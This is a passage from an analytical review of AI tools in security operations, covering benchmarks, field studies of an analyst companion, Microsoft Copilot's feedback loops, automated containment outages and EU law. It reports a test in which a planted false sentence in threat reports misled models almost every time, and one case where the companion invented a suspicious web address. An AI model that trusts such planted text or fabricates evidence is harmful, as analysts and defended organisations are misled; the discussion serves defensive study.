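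Mezzi and colleagues did not test manipulation by attackers, reasoning that the models already had enough problems without it. Qian tested a simple form of manipulation by adding one false sentence to each of 45 reports. When the sentence linked a fake vulnerability to the attack, the two cheaper models accepted it in 96% and 100% of cases. Their confidence in the fake vulnerability was about as high as in the real one.

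A person who had only the altered report might also believe the added sentence, since nothing in the text showed that it was false. A second version of the test gave a more worrying result. The added sentence said plainly that the fake vulnerability had nothing to do with the case, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the two in 27% of reports. GLM-5.3-Flash did so in under 5%.

Running the model again does not solve the problem, because the input still contains the same false sentence. A second model given the same text may make the same error. The check has to use a source the attacker does not control, such as the manufacturer, a trusted colleague or the organisation's own logs.

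Analysts' corrections can also spread the damage from false reports. If an analyst mistakenly marks a false report as credible, a tool that learns from her decisions will be more likely to rate the next one as credible too. A team can limit this by recording the basis for each correction, so that it can remove the affected examples when it discovers that the report was false.

### Openness that also helps attackers

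Analysts can supervise a tool better if they know which sources it follows, what data it was trained on and where its thresholds are, but attackers can use the same information. If the source list is public, they can see where to plant a false report, and if they know a threshold, they can keep their activity below it to avoid investigation. Riebe and colleagues heard about this conflict between transparency and security from their participants.

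Designers can resolve part of the conflict by giving different audiences different information. The analysts who use a tool need its full source list, thresholds and reasons. Outsiders often need only its purpose, error rates and the name of whoever is responsible for it. An independent auditor could inspect the rest in confidence. But insiders can leak information, and a public CERT may have to explain its methods to citizens and courts.

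Keeping the source list secret also gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can guess that a CERT follows the major manufacturers and the best-known researchers. Hiding the list from analysts would make it harder for them to notice that two reports came from the same place, or that a source had started to behave oddly. If a designer has to choose, I would usually give analysts the information and assume that attackers will learn some of it.

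Vasan and colleagues point out that a team running an open-weight model such as GLM 5.2 on its own computers doesn't have to send unredacted incident reports to another company. But attackers can download the same model and test how it responds to different texts. They can also experiment with many commercial models, though the provider may notice. For a team that handles confidential reports, the gain in privacy probably matters more than the added risk.

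### What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark score depends on the test procedure as well as the model. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One benchmark stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it gave an answer. Correcting this raised the model's score by 86 percentage points. When the researchers used the same procedure for all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in at least one ranking.

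Similar tests can also favour different models. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) describes AthenaBench as an extension of CTIBench that draws new questions from live databases. Berriche and colleagues compared two pairs of similar tasks from these benchmarks and found that the model rankings agreed only weakly. The tasks differed in whether they gave partial credit and whether they accepted alternative names for the same attacker. A buyer who relied on one ranking could therefore choose a different tool under different scoring rules.

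Some answer keys also contain errors. Berriche and colleagues checked 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and found that 238 of the official answers were wrong. The error rate across whole benchmarks is probably much lower, because they chose questions that looked suspicious. Four of the eight benchmarks consisted almost entirely of knowledge questions, which show little about how a model would handle a messy report.

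Even well-run benchmarks usually leave out information about the organisation being defended, so they can't show whether a model would recognise a scheduled backup or account for a gateway that a ministry bought without telling its IT department. The reports they use also stay the same, while attackers change their methods once defenders learn to recognise them. Ndichu and colleagues found persistent gaps in tests against adversaries who adapt in this way and in evidence that a system trained in one environment works in another.

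A team can fill some of these gaps by running its own test. It could collect a few hundred past reports and alerts, including some that its filters discarded, and have two analysts agree on the correct answers without seeing the tool's output. It should keep the newest cases for the final test, because the model may have been trained on older ones and the tool has to work on new attacks. The team could also add some harmless events that look suspicious and a few false reports. The test would be too small to catch rare failures, but it would measure the tool on the systems and sources that the team's analysts are responsible for.

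## Studies of systems in daily use

Tests on past cases can show how often a tool is right, but researchers have to watch analysts use it on live work to learn what they do with its answers. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) observed this for about 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked as junior analysts and built an AI tool for their coworkers.

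### A companion built on the job

The two doctoral researchers worked regular shifts in a team of 10 to 20 student analysts. They found that analysts spent only a small part of their time on each alert deciding whether it was an attack, and most of it moving information from one system to another. An analyst would look up an outside address in threat intelligence services, search the SIEM for the internal computer that had contacted it, trace that computer's network registration, and find its owner.

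The "companion" is a language-model agent that makes these lookups and drafts the closing report. It runs on a machine inside the SOC and can only read data, so it can waste time on a bad investigation but can't close a ticket or lock an account.

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou first timed themselves on eight tickets, working each one both by hand and with the companion. Their paper, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, reports an average time saving of about 40%. The saving depended heavily on the order. It was 56% on the four tickets they had already worked by hand, but only 4% on the four where they used the companion first. Comparing only first attempts removes the advantage of already knowing the ticket, and gives averages of 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the companion. This supports the claimed saving, though with only four tickets for each method.

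For the last four months of fieldwork, the researchers offered the companion to experienced colleagues. They analyzed 108 tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100. At first hardly anyone used the companion. It reported its lookups accurately as text, but analysts did not want to rely on text that a model had written, and one repeated the lookups by hand. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the companion rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four.

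A screenshot lets an analyst confirm in seconds that a threat intelligence service returned a particular result, but it can't show whether the companion looked up the right thing or skipped a source. Screenshots therefore help more with checking an "attack" verdict than a "harmless" one.

Analysts could also rewrite the companion's instructions, including the order of its lookups, the conditions for abandoning a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report. Banstola and colleagues measured how much of each draft's wording reached the final report. The median was 98% on 55 tickets where the analyst had written the instructions, and 70% on 38 tickets with the original ones. A report written from scratch still scored about 50%, because it described the same incident. A revision by the researchers that changed only the layout scored 94% on 15 tickets, so much of the improvement may come from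 using the layout analysts prefer.

Personal instructions can also pass an analyst's blind spots on to the companion. Some analysts stopped checking outside addresses once they had found a plausible harmless explanation. An analyst who writes this habit into the instructions will get a companion that stops at the same point on every ticket.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change during six months in a multinational company's SOC. The researchers built a tool that writes database searches for analysts. The first version relied mostly on examples from a vendor's website and had no separate field for an alert's logs, so it filled its searches with generic or invented values. Analysts used it more after the researchers added a field for logs and the SOC director told staff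 to contribute real searches. Collecting those searches took time from people who were already busy. The two research teams share members, so the studies are not fully independent.

### What reached the final report

The university analysts reused text from the companion's draft on more than 90% of tickets, but they accepted its judgement less often:

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
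|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 of 108 (91%) |
| Recommended action | 74 of 108 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 of 108 (67%) |

On the other 34 tickets, analysts removed the recommended action and filed the report as needing no action. They had clearly read at least that part of the draft, and they treated the evidence and the conclusion separately. They could not have done this if they had only been able to approve or reject the whole draft.

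Reuse is weaker evidence that the text was accurate. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy more directly in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* by asking Google analysts to compare summaries with the records of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone omitted important details in 35% of comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. When analysts corrected the model's drafts, two other analysts preferred the result to the original human summary in 77% of comparisons. The university study includes no such independent check, so some of the reused text may contain mistakes that nobody noticed.

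On 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty. The deletions may have been right, since analysts had information about the university that the companion lacked. But a manager reading the report later can't tell that the evidence had looked unclear.

The three main users had median times of 8, 10 and 21 minutes from loading a ticket to closing it, including interruptions. Nobody had recorded how long they took without the companion, so Banstola and colleagues compared these times with the analysts' own estimates of that and put the saving at 30–50%. Such estimates can be far off, as the novices' were in Microsoft's earlier trial of an AI assistant.

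### Matches, conflicts and accepted "benign" verdicts

The companion and the analyst gave the same verdict on 72 tickets and opposite verdicts on seven. On the other 29, one of them called the case uncertain. The published counts are detailed enough to work out the full comparison:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
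| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In all seven conflicts, the companion labeled the activity malicious in its draft and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the companion. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address, and the alert's documentation linked to a sample of malware that uses such sites. The companion's draft described the malware as being on the computer, although it had found no sign of this.

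The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a rule had matched an attack pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analyst saw nothing left to do. Yang and colleagues, who classified alerts at the supercomputing centre, would probably have counted a blocked attack as a real attack that failed. The companion's labels and the analyst's may reflect different definitions of "benign" rather than different accounts of what happened.

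In these cases, analysts did not simply accept alarming verdicts. One analyst also discovered that the companion had invented a suspicious web address, which appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Of the 36 verdicts that analysts changed, 34 became less serious, which usually also meant less work. Analysts sent the companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Catching that one invention does not show how many others went unnoticed.

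Analysts accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts. The companion may have been right every time, which is quite possible when most alerts are harmless. But analysts in the phishing trial accepted 46% of wrong "not malicious" verdicts. At that rate, the chance that nobody would object was 46% if one of the 38 was wrong and about 10% if three were. Many missed attacks are therefore unlikely if these analysts were as sceptical as those in the trial, but if they rarely questioned a "benign" verdict, their acceptance is almost no evidence that the verdicts were right.

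Most field studies have the same limit, because a closed ticket records what somebody decided, so an attack that everyone overlooked has the same record as a harmless event. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some tickets. Redoing all 38 tickets at 15 minutes each would take less than ten hours. Even if the new analysts found no mistakes and made none, the companion's "benign" verdicts could still be wrong up to about 8% of the time, because 38 is a small sample.

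Analysts' vigilance may also change. They used the experimental companion at their own risk, and the researchers acknowledge that official approval could affect how much people trust it. Near the end of the study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that they worry more about missed attacks as they delegate more, and the companion study could not detect such misses.

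### Asking for explanations

The companion offered a verdict on every ticket, whereas the analysts in *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) chose what to ask. The study examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, often what a command did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a decision, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence they can interpret themselves, and recommend that tools show evidence before verdicts.

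This preference may be real, but the set-up also encouraged it. GPT-4 could not see the SOC's systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. The model therefore had so little of the evidence that asking it whether an alert was an attack made little sense. It made much more sense to ask what a command does, because the answer is mostly the same in every organisation.

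An explanation can also influence the decision. GPT-4's answers often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended what to do next. An analyst who asks only what a command does and learns that it is a common administrative task may close the alert without asking for a verdict. Counting questions can't show how often this happened.

In Singh and colleagues' study, use of GPT-4 was voluntary and uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts used it only lightly. Some stopped after a refusal or wrong answers, but others continued despite errors. Daily queries rose from fewer than 10 in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024, so some analysts evidently found it useful. The study had no data on whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether analysts made better decisions.

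### Resolution times after Copilot

An early attempt to measure results across many organisations looked at speed. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and 88 similar ones that had not. All three researchers worked for Microsoft. They compared how resolution times changed in the two groups:

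reduction = 1 − (adopters' time after ÷ before) ÷ (others' time after ÷ before).

For example, if adopters' times fell from 60 minutes to 48 while the others' rose from 60 to 66, the reduction would be 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or 27%. Across 95,522 incidents, the researchers found no significant change in the first two months and a 30% reduction from the third month onwards, possibly because teams need time to learn the tool. The 30% reduction was barely significant by the usual statistical standard, and it was not significant in several alternative versions of the analysis.

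The main difficulty is that organisations chose whether to buy Copilot. Matching can allow for their industry, country and number of software licences, but not for a manager who received a larger budget and spent it on Copilot, two new analysts and a training course in the same month. Bono and colleagues point this out, and add that the organisations with the most to gain are the most likely to buy, so others should expect a smaller benefit.

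Resolution time is also a poor measure of supervision. It ends when an analyst marks an incident as resolved, whether or not the decision was correct. The average would fall if analysts began to accept summaries without opening the evidence, just as it would if they became better at their jobs.

### Copilot Guided Response

Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security*, explain how one part of Copilot works. Guided Response, which Microsoft launched in April 2024, gives analysts three kinds of recommendation:

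| Task | Recommendation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | True positive, false positive or benign positive | 41% of incidents |
| Investigation | Up to five similar incidents from the same organisation | 98% of incidents |
| Containment | Restrict an account, isolate a device or stop a virtual machine | 62% of alerts |

The 2024 design used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to generate its triage and containment recommendations. The system withheld recommendations below a confidence threshold, set so that about 90% of those it showed would be correct. Microsoft has since extended the product to also generate recommendations when an incident involves an address or file that its threat intelligence lists as malicious.

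Analysts confirm or dismiss each recommendation, and 89% of their responses were positive, but a confirmation shows only that someone agreed. Microsoft describes containment and other steps as one-click actions, but advises analysts to treat recommendations as guidance and validate high-impact actions first. A log of clicks can't show whether an analyst followed this advice.

The triage model is retrained on the grades that customers give incidents. Every week, the system collects these grades and drops incidents that nobody graded. If an incident's grades conflict, the system uses the most common one and counts a tie as a true positive. It trains a new model on 70% of the graded incidents, uses 10% to choose the settings and tests the result on the remaining 20%. The organisation's identity is one of the inputs, so the model can learn a particular SOC's habits. This helps when the SOC closes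 an alert because it knows the alert comes from its own backup system, but does harm when the SOC has been closing the alert for years without checking.

The model's precision averaged 87% and its recall 86% across the three grades. Freitas and Gharib say the model rarely classifies a true positive as harmless, and give a figure of 2.4%, which is 220 cases out of all 9,160 incidents in one regional test. Customers had graded only 1,149 of those incidents as true positives, so the model classified 19% of the true positives as harmless. In practice, the confidence threshold would have withheld some of these recommendations, but 19% is more useful than 2.4% for judging how much checking the model needs.

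### Learning from decisions it influenced

A model that learns from analysts' grades can improve as long as the grades are independent of its advice. Once analysts see a recommendation before they grade an incident, some of their mistakes will match the model's, and a test based on those grades will count the shared mistakes as correct answers.

Suppose 100 real attacks reach a model that calls 20 of them harmless. Assume that analysts err at the rates measured in the phishing trial, and leave harmless incidents aside:

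| | Analysts don't see the verdict | Analysts see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the model missed, graded as attacks | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Attacks the model caught, graded as attacks | 66 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Attacks graded as harmless | 17 | 19 |
| Model's apparent miss rate | 20% | 14% |

The apparent miss rate is the first row divided by the sum of the first two rows. The model performs equally well in both columns, but it seems to miss about a third fewer attacks when analysts see its verdicts. If analysts accepted every verdict, its apparent miss rate would be zero.

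Analysts wrongly grade a similar number of attacks as harmless in both cases, but 9 of the 19 are now attacks the model also missed, compared with 3 of 17. The next version of the model trains on these grades, so it gets more examples that repeat the old model's mistakes and fewer that correct them.

Freitas and Gharib list ten training steps, none of which separates the grades analysts gave independently from those they gave after seeing a recommendation. The paper appeared a few months after the launch, so this omission may have had little effect on the published results. It would matter more as more customers used the recommendations.

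A vendor could hide the recommendation on a small random sample of incidents and use only analysts' grades of those incidents for testing. To measure a miss rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, it would need roughly 250 real attacks. If real attacks made up the same share of incidents as in the regional test, the sample would need about 2,000 incidents, which Microsoft could collect far more easily than a single SOC. But analysts would have to grade the whole sample, including incidents they would normally leave alone.

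The problem also affects a newer Microsoft agent that re-examines incidents and raises alerts about malicious activity that other detectors missed. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports 80% precision, based on 1,088 alerts that customers graded over 120 days. Each alert came with the agent's own description of the attack, which could influence the grade. Only 208 organisations graded any alerts in the sample, although tens of thousands have the agent. Customers also can't grade an alert that the agent failed to raise, so their feedback can't be used to measure recall.

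The researchers' second test is harder to distort in this way because the answers existed before the agent ran. They took ten complex incidents, removed the alerts about one stage of each attack, and had experts compare the agent's findings with the removed alerts. With the model GPT-5.4, the agent's precision was 97% and its recall 66%. The test still covers only activity that some detector had already caught, and ten serious incidents can't show how many false alarms the agent would raise on an ordinary day.

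The agent's designers also hide existing alerts from it while it gathers evidence, so that the alerts don't bias it towards finding an attack. An analyst who reads the agent's description before grading has no similar protection against being biased by that description.

### Who can change what

In all these systems an analyst can reject an answer, but they differ in whether she can prevent the same mistake tomorrow:

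| System | One answer | The rules | The sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| University companion | Analyst rewrites the draft and sets the verdict | Each analyst can write her own instructions | Analyst sets the order of lookups; developers add new tools |
| Company search tool | Analyst uses or discards the search | Analysts add examples | Analyst supplies logs; a governance team approves automatic access |
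| GPT-4 at eSentire | Analyst uses or ignores the answer | Analyst can change only her own question | Analyst pastes in what company policy allows |
| Copilot Guided Response | Analyst confirms or dismisses it | Administrators upload guidelines; customers' grades shape later models | Mostly set by Microsoft and the products the organisation uses |

Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization* describes a system in which only administrators can upload, approve or delete an organisation's guidelines. Security operators can only read them. An operator who sees the same bad recommendation every day has full authority to dismiss it and grade the incident correctly, but very little authority over the tool. Her grade is one of thousands, and she may never learn whether it made any difference.

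The university companion gives analysts much more control over the rules, but two analysts with different instructions could get different verdicts on the same alert. If one analyst's instructions contain a mistake, the others might not notice it.

De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, propose stricter central control. An AI system could search only permitted sources of security data, using approved templates, with limits on how much it retrieves. A person would approve sensitive searches, and a review board would decide when the system was ready for wider use. This would prevent some intrusive or expensive searches, but an analyst who needed an unlisted source during an attack might have to wait. The proposal is a design whose value has not yet been shown in a working SOC.

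One recurring alert at the university illustrates the choice. The companion marked 15 tickets as uncertain because a computer had opened one kind of tunnel to the internet, and analysts closed all 15 as benign because students often run such tunnels. Adding this fact to the instructions would save analysts from repeating the correction, but it would also help an attacker who used such a tunnel. The SOC could let the analyst who noticed the pattern write the rule, ask a colleague to review it, and have someone fully investigate a few of these alerts each month without seeing the companion's verdict.

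## Automatic response, its failures and legal duties

The university's companion could only read data, so its mistakes did little harm unless an analyst acted on them. A tool that can isolate a computer or lock an account does harm directly when it is wrong. It can also stop an attack while the analyst is still opening the alert, so the case for removing human approval is stronger here than at any earlier step.

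### How fast attackers move

Breakout time is how long attackers take to get from the first computer they enter to another one on the same network. The *Global Threat Report* from the security vendor CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes.

A SOC that requires human approval must notice the alert, investigate it and decide within that time. In the simulation of 73 attack cases described earlier, an analyst who reviewed every alert took about as long to contain an attack as the average breakout takes. Automatic response was faster but contained only about half as many attacks as the analyst did. Neither would have been fast enough to stop the 27-second breakout.

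Many criminal groups break in and then hand their access to a second group, which installs ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident response business, Mandiant, finds that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, which leaves little to hand over. Defenders should therefore treat a routine malware alert as urgent.

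In the same investigations, the median time that attackers spent in a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days. Removing a 30-minute wait for approval would shorten a 14-day intrusion by less than 0.2%, and an automatic tool can't contain an undetected attack. Speed matters most against ransomware that has already been detected.

Attackers also exploit new flaws quickly. CrowdStrike's later *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes Chinese-linked groups exploiting critical flaws within 24 hours of demonstration code being published. In the gateway example, the researcher's post included such code. A CERT that needs several hours to collect signatures for its warning could use up much of the time its readers have to patch. As SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) points out, the CrowdStrike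 report now counts automated attacks as well as those that people carry out by hand, so its totals are hard to compare with earlier ones.

Evidence that AI has increased the number of attacks is recent. In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were using AI agents inside software designed for testing defences. These tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run, but they are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now.

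The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. An attacker's agent might take only minutes to find a forgotten access key that would once have gone unnoticed for years. Deleting the key is a better defence than containing whoever uses it, and is much less likely to cause an outage. This weakens the case for making autonomous containment a first priority, though automatic tools are also most likely to recognise an attack correctly when it is noisy and exploits a known weakness.

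A week later the NCSC sounded more urgent. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, which leaves little time to test the patches.

### Security measures that caused outages

The best-known case is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. A faulty update caused it, not a wrong decision by a machine-learning model. CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers new data for recognising attacks. The data referred to 21 input values, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, and the computers crashed when the software looked for the last one. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, including many in airlines, hospitals and banks.

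CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Customers could delay new versions of the software but not this kind of update.

On 20 April 2025, while cancelling some login tokens it had recorded by mistake, Microsoft sent customers false alerts that users' credentials might have leaked. The fault was again in ordinary software. Some organisations had set Entra, Microsoft's login service, to block any user with a high risk score, so it locked people out before anyone had checked the alerts.

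The third case is closer to a wrong judgement about a threat. On 2 September 2026, Microsoft Defender classified links to Google search results as malicious and blocked them in emails and Teams messages. TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware* quotes Microsoft blaming "inaccurate" behaviour in threat detection, which could refer to a learned model or a fixed rule.

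| Case | What ran without approval | Who could stop it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An update to detection data | CrowdStrike | Withdrawn after 78 minutes; about 97% of Windows installations back online after six days |
| Microsoft Entra, 2025 | Account locks under customers' own rules | Each customer's administrators, by marking users as safe | False alerts for five hours, then as fast as administrators unlocked accounts |
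| Microsoft Defender, 2026 | Blocking of links | Microsoft, by correcting the classification | About seven and a half hours, longer for some users |

Any analyst would have rejected a block on Google, but a product that checks links as people click on them can't wait for an analyst. The power to lift a wrong block locally is more useful than an analyst's approval. Administrators had that power in the Entra case. In the CrowdStrike case, security managers were responsible to their employers for computers they could neither protect from the update nor restart remotely.

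These cases can't show how often automatic action goes wrong, because the news doesn't cover wrongly isolated laptops or attacks that a tool stopped.

People can also cause outages while trying to prevent attacks, and human approval offers limited protection if the people approving a change have no time to test it. In November 2026 the US had a series of outages, including one that affected millions of Microsoft 365 email users and another that halted flight departures for several hours. Joe Levy, chief executive of the security vendor Sophos, said much of the disruption probably came from errors organisations made while patching and reconfiguring their systems to prepare for AI-driven attacks (Alspach, 2026, *Why The Push To Prevent AI Attacks May Be Fueling Outages*). He inferred this from what the companies had disclosed. Former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly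 can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

### Limits set in advance

If nobody approves each action, analysts control the response through limits they set beforehand. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has proposed judging the risk of an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

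In the gateway example, blocking the attacker's address is easy to reverse, but taking the whole gateway offline disconnects everyone who works remotely, possibly including the administrator who would have to turn it back on. An action is reversible only if the means of reversing it still work afterwards. The crashed computers in the CrowdStrike case posed the same problem.

**Time-limited containment.** The cost rule treated a wrong block as a fixed cost, but the cost usually grows until somebody lifts the block. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, and *L* the extra loss if the tool waits for approval and the threat is real. Let *b* be the cost per minute of isolating a harmless computer, and *t* the number of minutes until an analyst reviews the case. Isolating the computer at once is cheaper than waiting if (1 − *p*)*bt* < *pL*, or

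*p* > *bt* ÷ (*bt* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 20,000 in each case (all the figures are invented):

| Computer | Cost per minute | Review after | Isolate at once if the threat probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 20 | 30 minutes | 2.9% |
| Hospital medication server | 500 | 30 minutes | 43% |
| Hospital medication server | 500 | 4 minutes | 9.1% |

A 10% chance of an attack justifies isolating the laptop immediately, but it justifies isolating the server only if someone will look at the case within a few minutes. A SOC with analysts on call day and night can therefore let its tools act on weaker evidence than one staffed only during office hours. The formula doesn't count any downtime after the isolation ends, although a server interrupted during a task may take longer to recover.

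The SOC can guarantee a maximum *t* by making the isolation expire unless an analyst confirms it. But if the threat was real and nobody looked, the attacker regains access to the computer. A laptop isolated at night might as well stay isolated until morning. For the medication server, the tool should phone somebody well before the isolation expires.

**Staged rollout.** If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the affected computers and checked the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It has since introduced staged releases for updates of this kind and given customers more control over when they receive them. The drawback is that customers at the end of the queue wait longer for the newest detection data.

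A SOC can similarly test a new rule of its own by running it for a day in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. If the rule would block Google, that would appear in the records within minutes.

Many SOCs would want to forbid a tool from isolating login or backup servers, because a mistake there stops everyone's work. But Kutscher reports that ransomware groups deliberately target backups, login services and the systems that manage virtual machines, so a list of exempt systems can be close to a list of what attackers want most. For these systems, the tool could take a smaller step, such as ending one suspicious login session, while it calls an analyst.

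A cap on the number of accounts a tool may lock in an hour would have reduced the damage from the false Entra alerts. But it would also leave an attacker who had taken over more accounts than the cap allowed in control of some of them. An analyst should find out immediately when a tool reaches its cap, because either the tool is badly wrong or the attack is large. Caps also help if attackers trigger lockouts on purpose, for example by entering wrong passwords until the tool locks out an entire department.

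These limits need to be enforced outside the model. NCSC guidance on AI agents, as quoted by DIGIT, warns organisations not to "rely on prompting alone" and recommends combining prompts with technical controls. A SOC that never wants its tool to isolate medication servers should withhold that permission as well as write the rule into the prompt. The guidance also recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses and named people responsible for what an agent does.

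Somebody should check automatic actions soon enough to undo them, along with a sample of alerts on which the tool did nothing. Reviewing only the actions will push the SOC towards a tool that acts too rarely. CyberMaterial reports that the NCSC and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, the US and New Zealand warn that problems are harder to detect when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

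### The dispute over autonomous defence

Much of the case for autonomous response comes from security vendors that sell it. CrowdStrike's announcement of its breakout figures quotes an executive saying that "Security teams must operate faster than the adversary to win", and advertises the company's "automated protection and remediation". In the trade press, *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can respond at machine speed.

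Ali and Fransen (2025), researchers at the Dutch research institute TNO, have no product to sell but reach a similar conclusion. In *Set of ACR development guidelines*, they argue that modern networks are too large and complex for people to oversee every component or respond to every threat in real time. Attacks increasingly run at machine speed, while most responses still happen at human speed. They want systems that can withstand attacks, recover and adapt without direct human control. They have some stake in the idea because their report is part of a TNO research programme on this kind of autonomy, and they argue that such systems are needed without measuring whether they work better.

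Chismon gives the opposing argument. Automated systems work well with clear signals, and an attacker's tool gets one because the malware either connects back or doesn't. Defenders often have no such signal to show that an action has worked. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a defensive action takes place on the live systems it is supposed to protect, and a bad patch or firewall rule can stop the business as effectively as an intruder. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between the two kinds of outage. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

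His argument is stronger for some actions than others. It may take days to discover whether a firewall change has broken an obscure business process, but a tool can easily check whether it has cut a computer off from the network. Waiting for approval also affects live systems if ransomware is spreading through them.

The NCSC itself announced plans for autonomous defence in July 2026. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes the project, Cyber Shield, as a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisages agents that defend "without necessarily needing human intervention". Chismon objects that such defence is not ready to rely on yet. He recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts.

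People disagree partly because they use "autonomous" for very different tools. The supercomputing centre's router has blocked addresses by itself since 2020, and few people would object to that. Ali and Fransen reserve the word for systems that choose between courses of action and learn from the results. They consider such autonomy pointless in stable, predictable settings, where fixed rules are simpler and more transparent. But predictability is also one of Chismon's criteria for judging whether automation is safe. So autonomous agents offer the greatest advantage over fixed rules in situations where their designers can least predict what they will do. For now, this favours fixed rules for urgent and familiar cases, such as known ransomware on a laptop, and a person on call for the rest.

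### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed legal description of human oversight, but it probably doesn't apply to most security tools. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the danger of over-reliance, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Giving an analyst a score, two buttons and eleven seconds per alert would not meet this standard.

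The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running critical infrastructure such as electricity, water or digital networks. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count. The recital is clear, although recitals guide interpretation and are not binding by themselves. The Act therefore usually does not require effective oversight of security software that can disconnect a power company's control room, although it does for software that ranks job applicants.

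The word "solely" leaves some doubt. A tool that looks for intruders in a waterworks and also shuts valves when the pressure is abnormal may still be a safety component. A tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could be high-risk because the Act also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour.

Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. As of December 2026, nobody can enforce it yet, but designers can use it as a checklist.

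NIS2 matters more to SOCs today. This EU directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, as well as many public bodies and companies that run security for others. Article 20 requires their top managers to approve cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold these managers liable if their organisation breaks the directive's cybersecurity rules. The directive leaves the details to national law, and Germany's version took effect only in December 2025.

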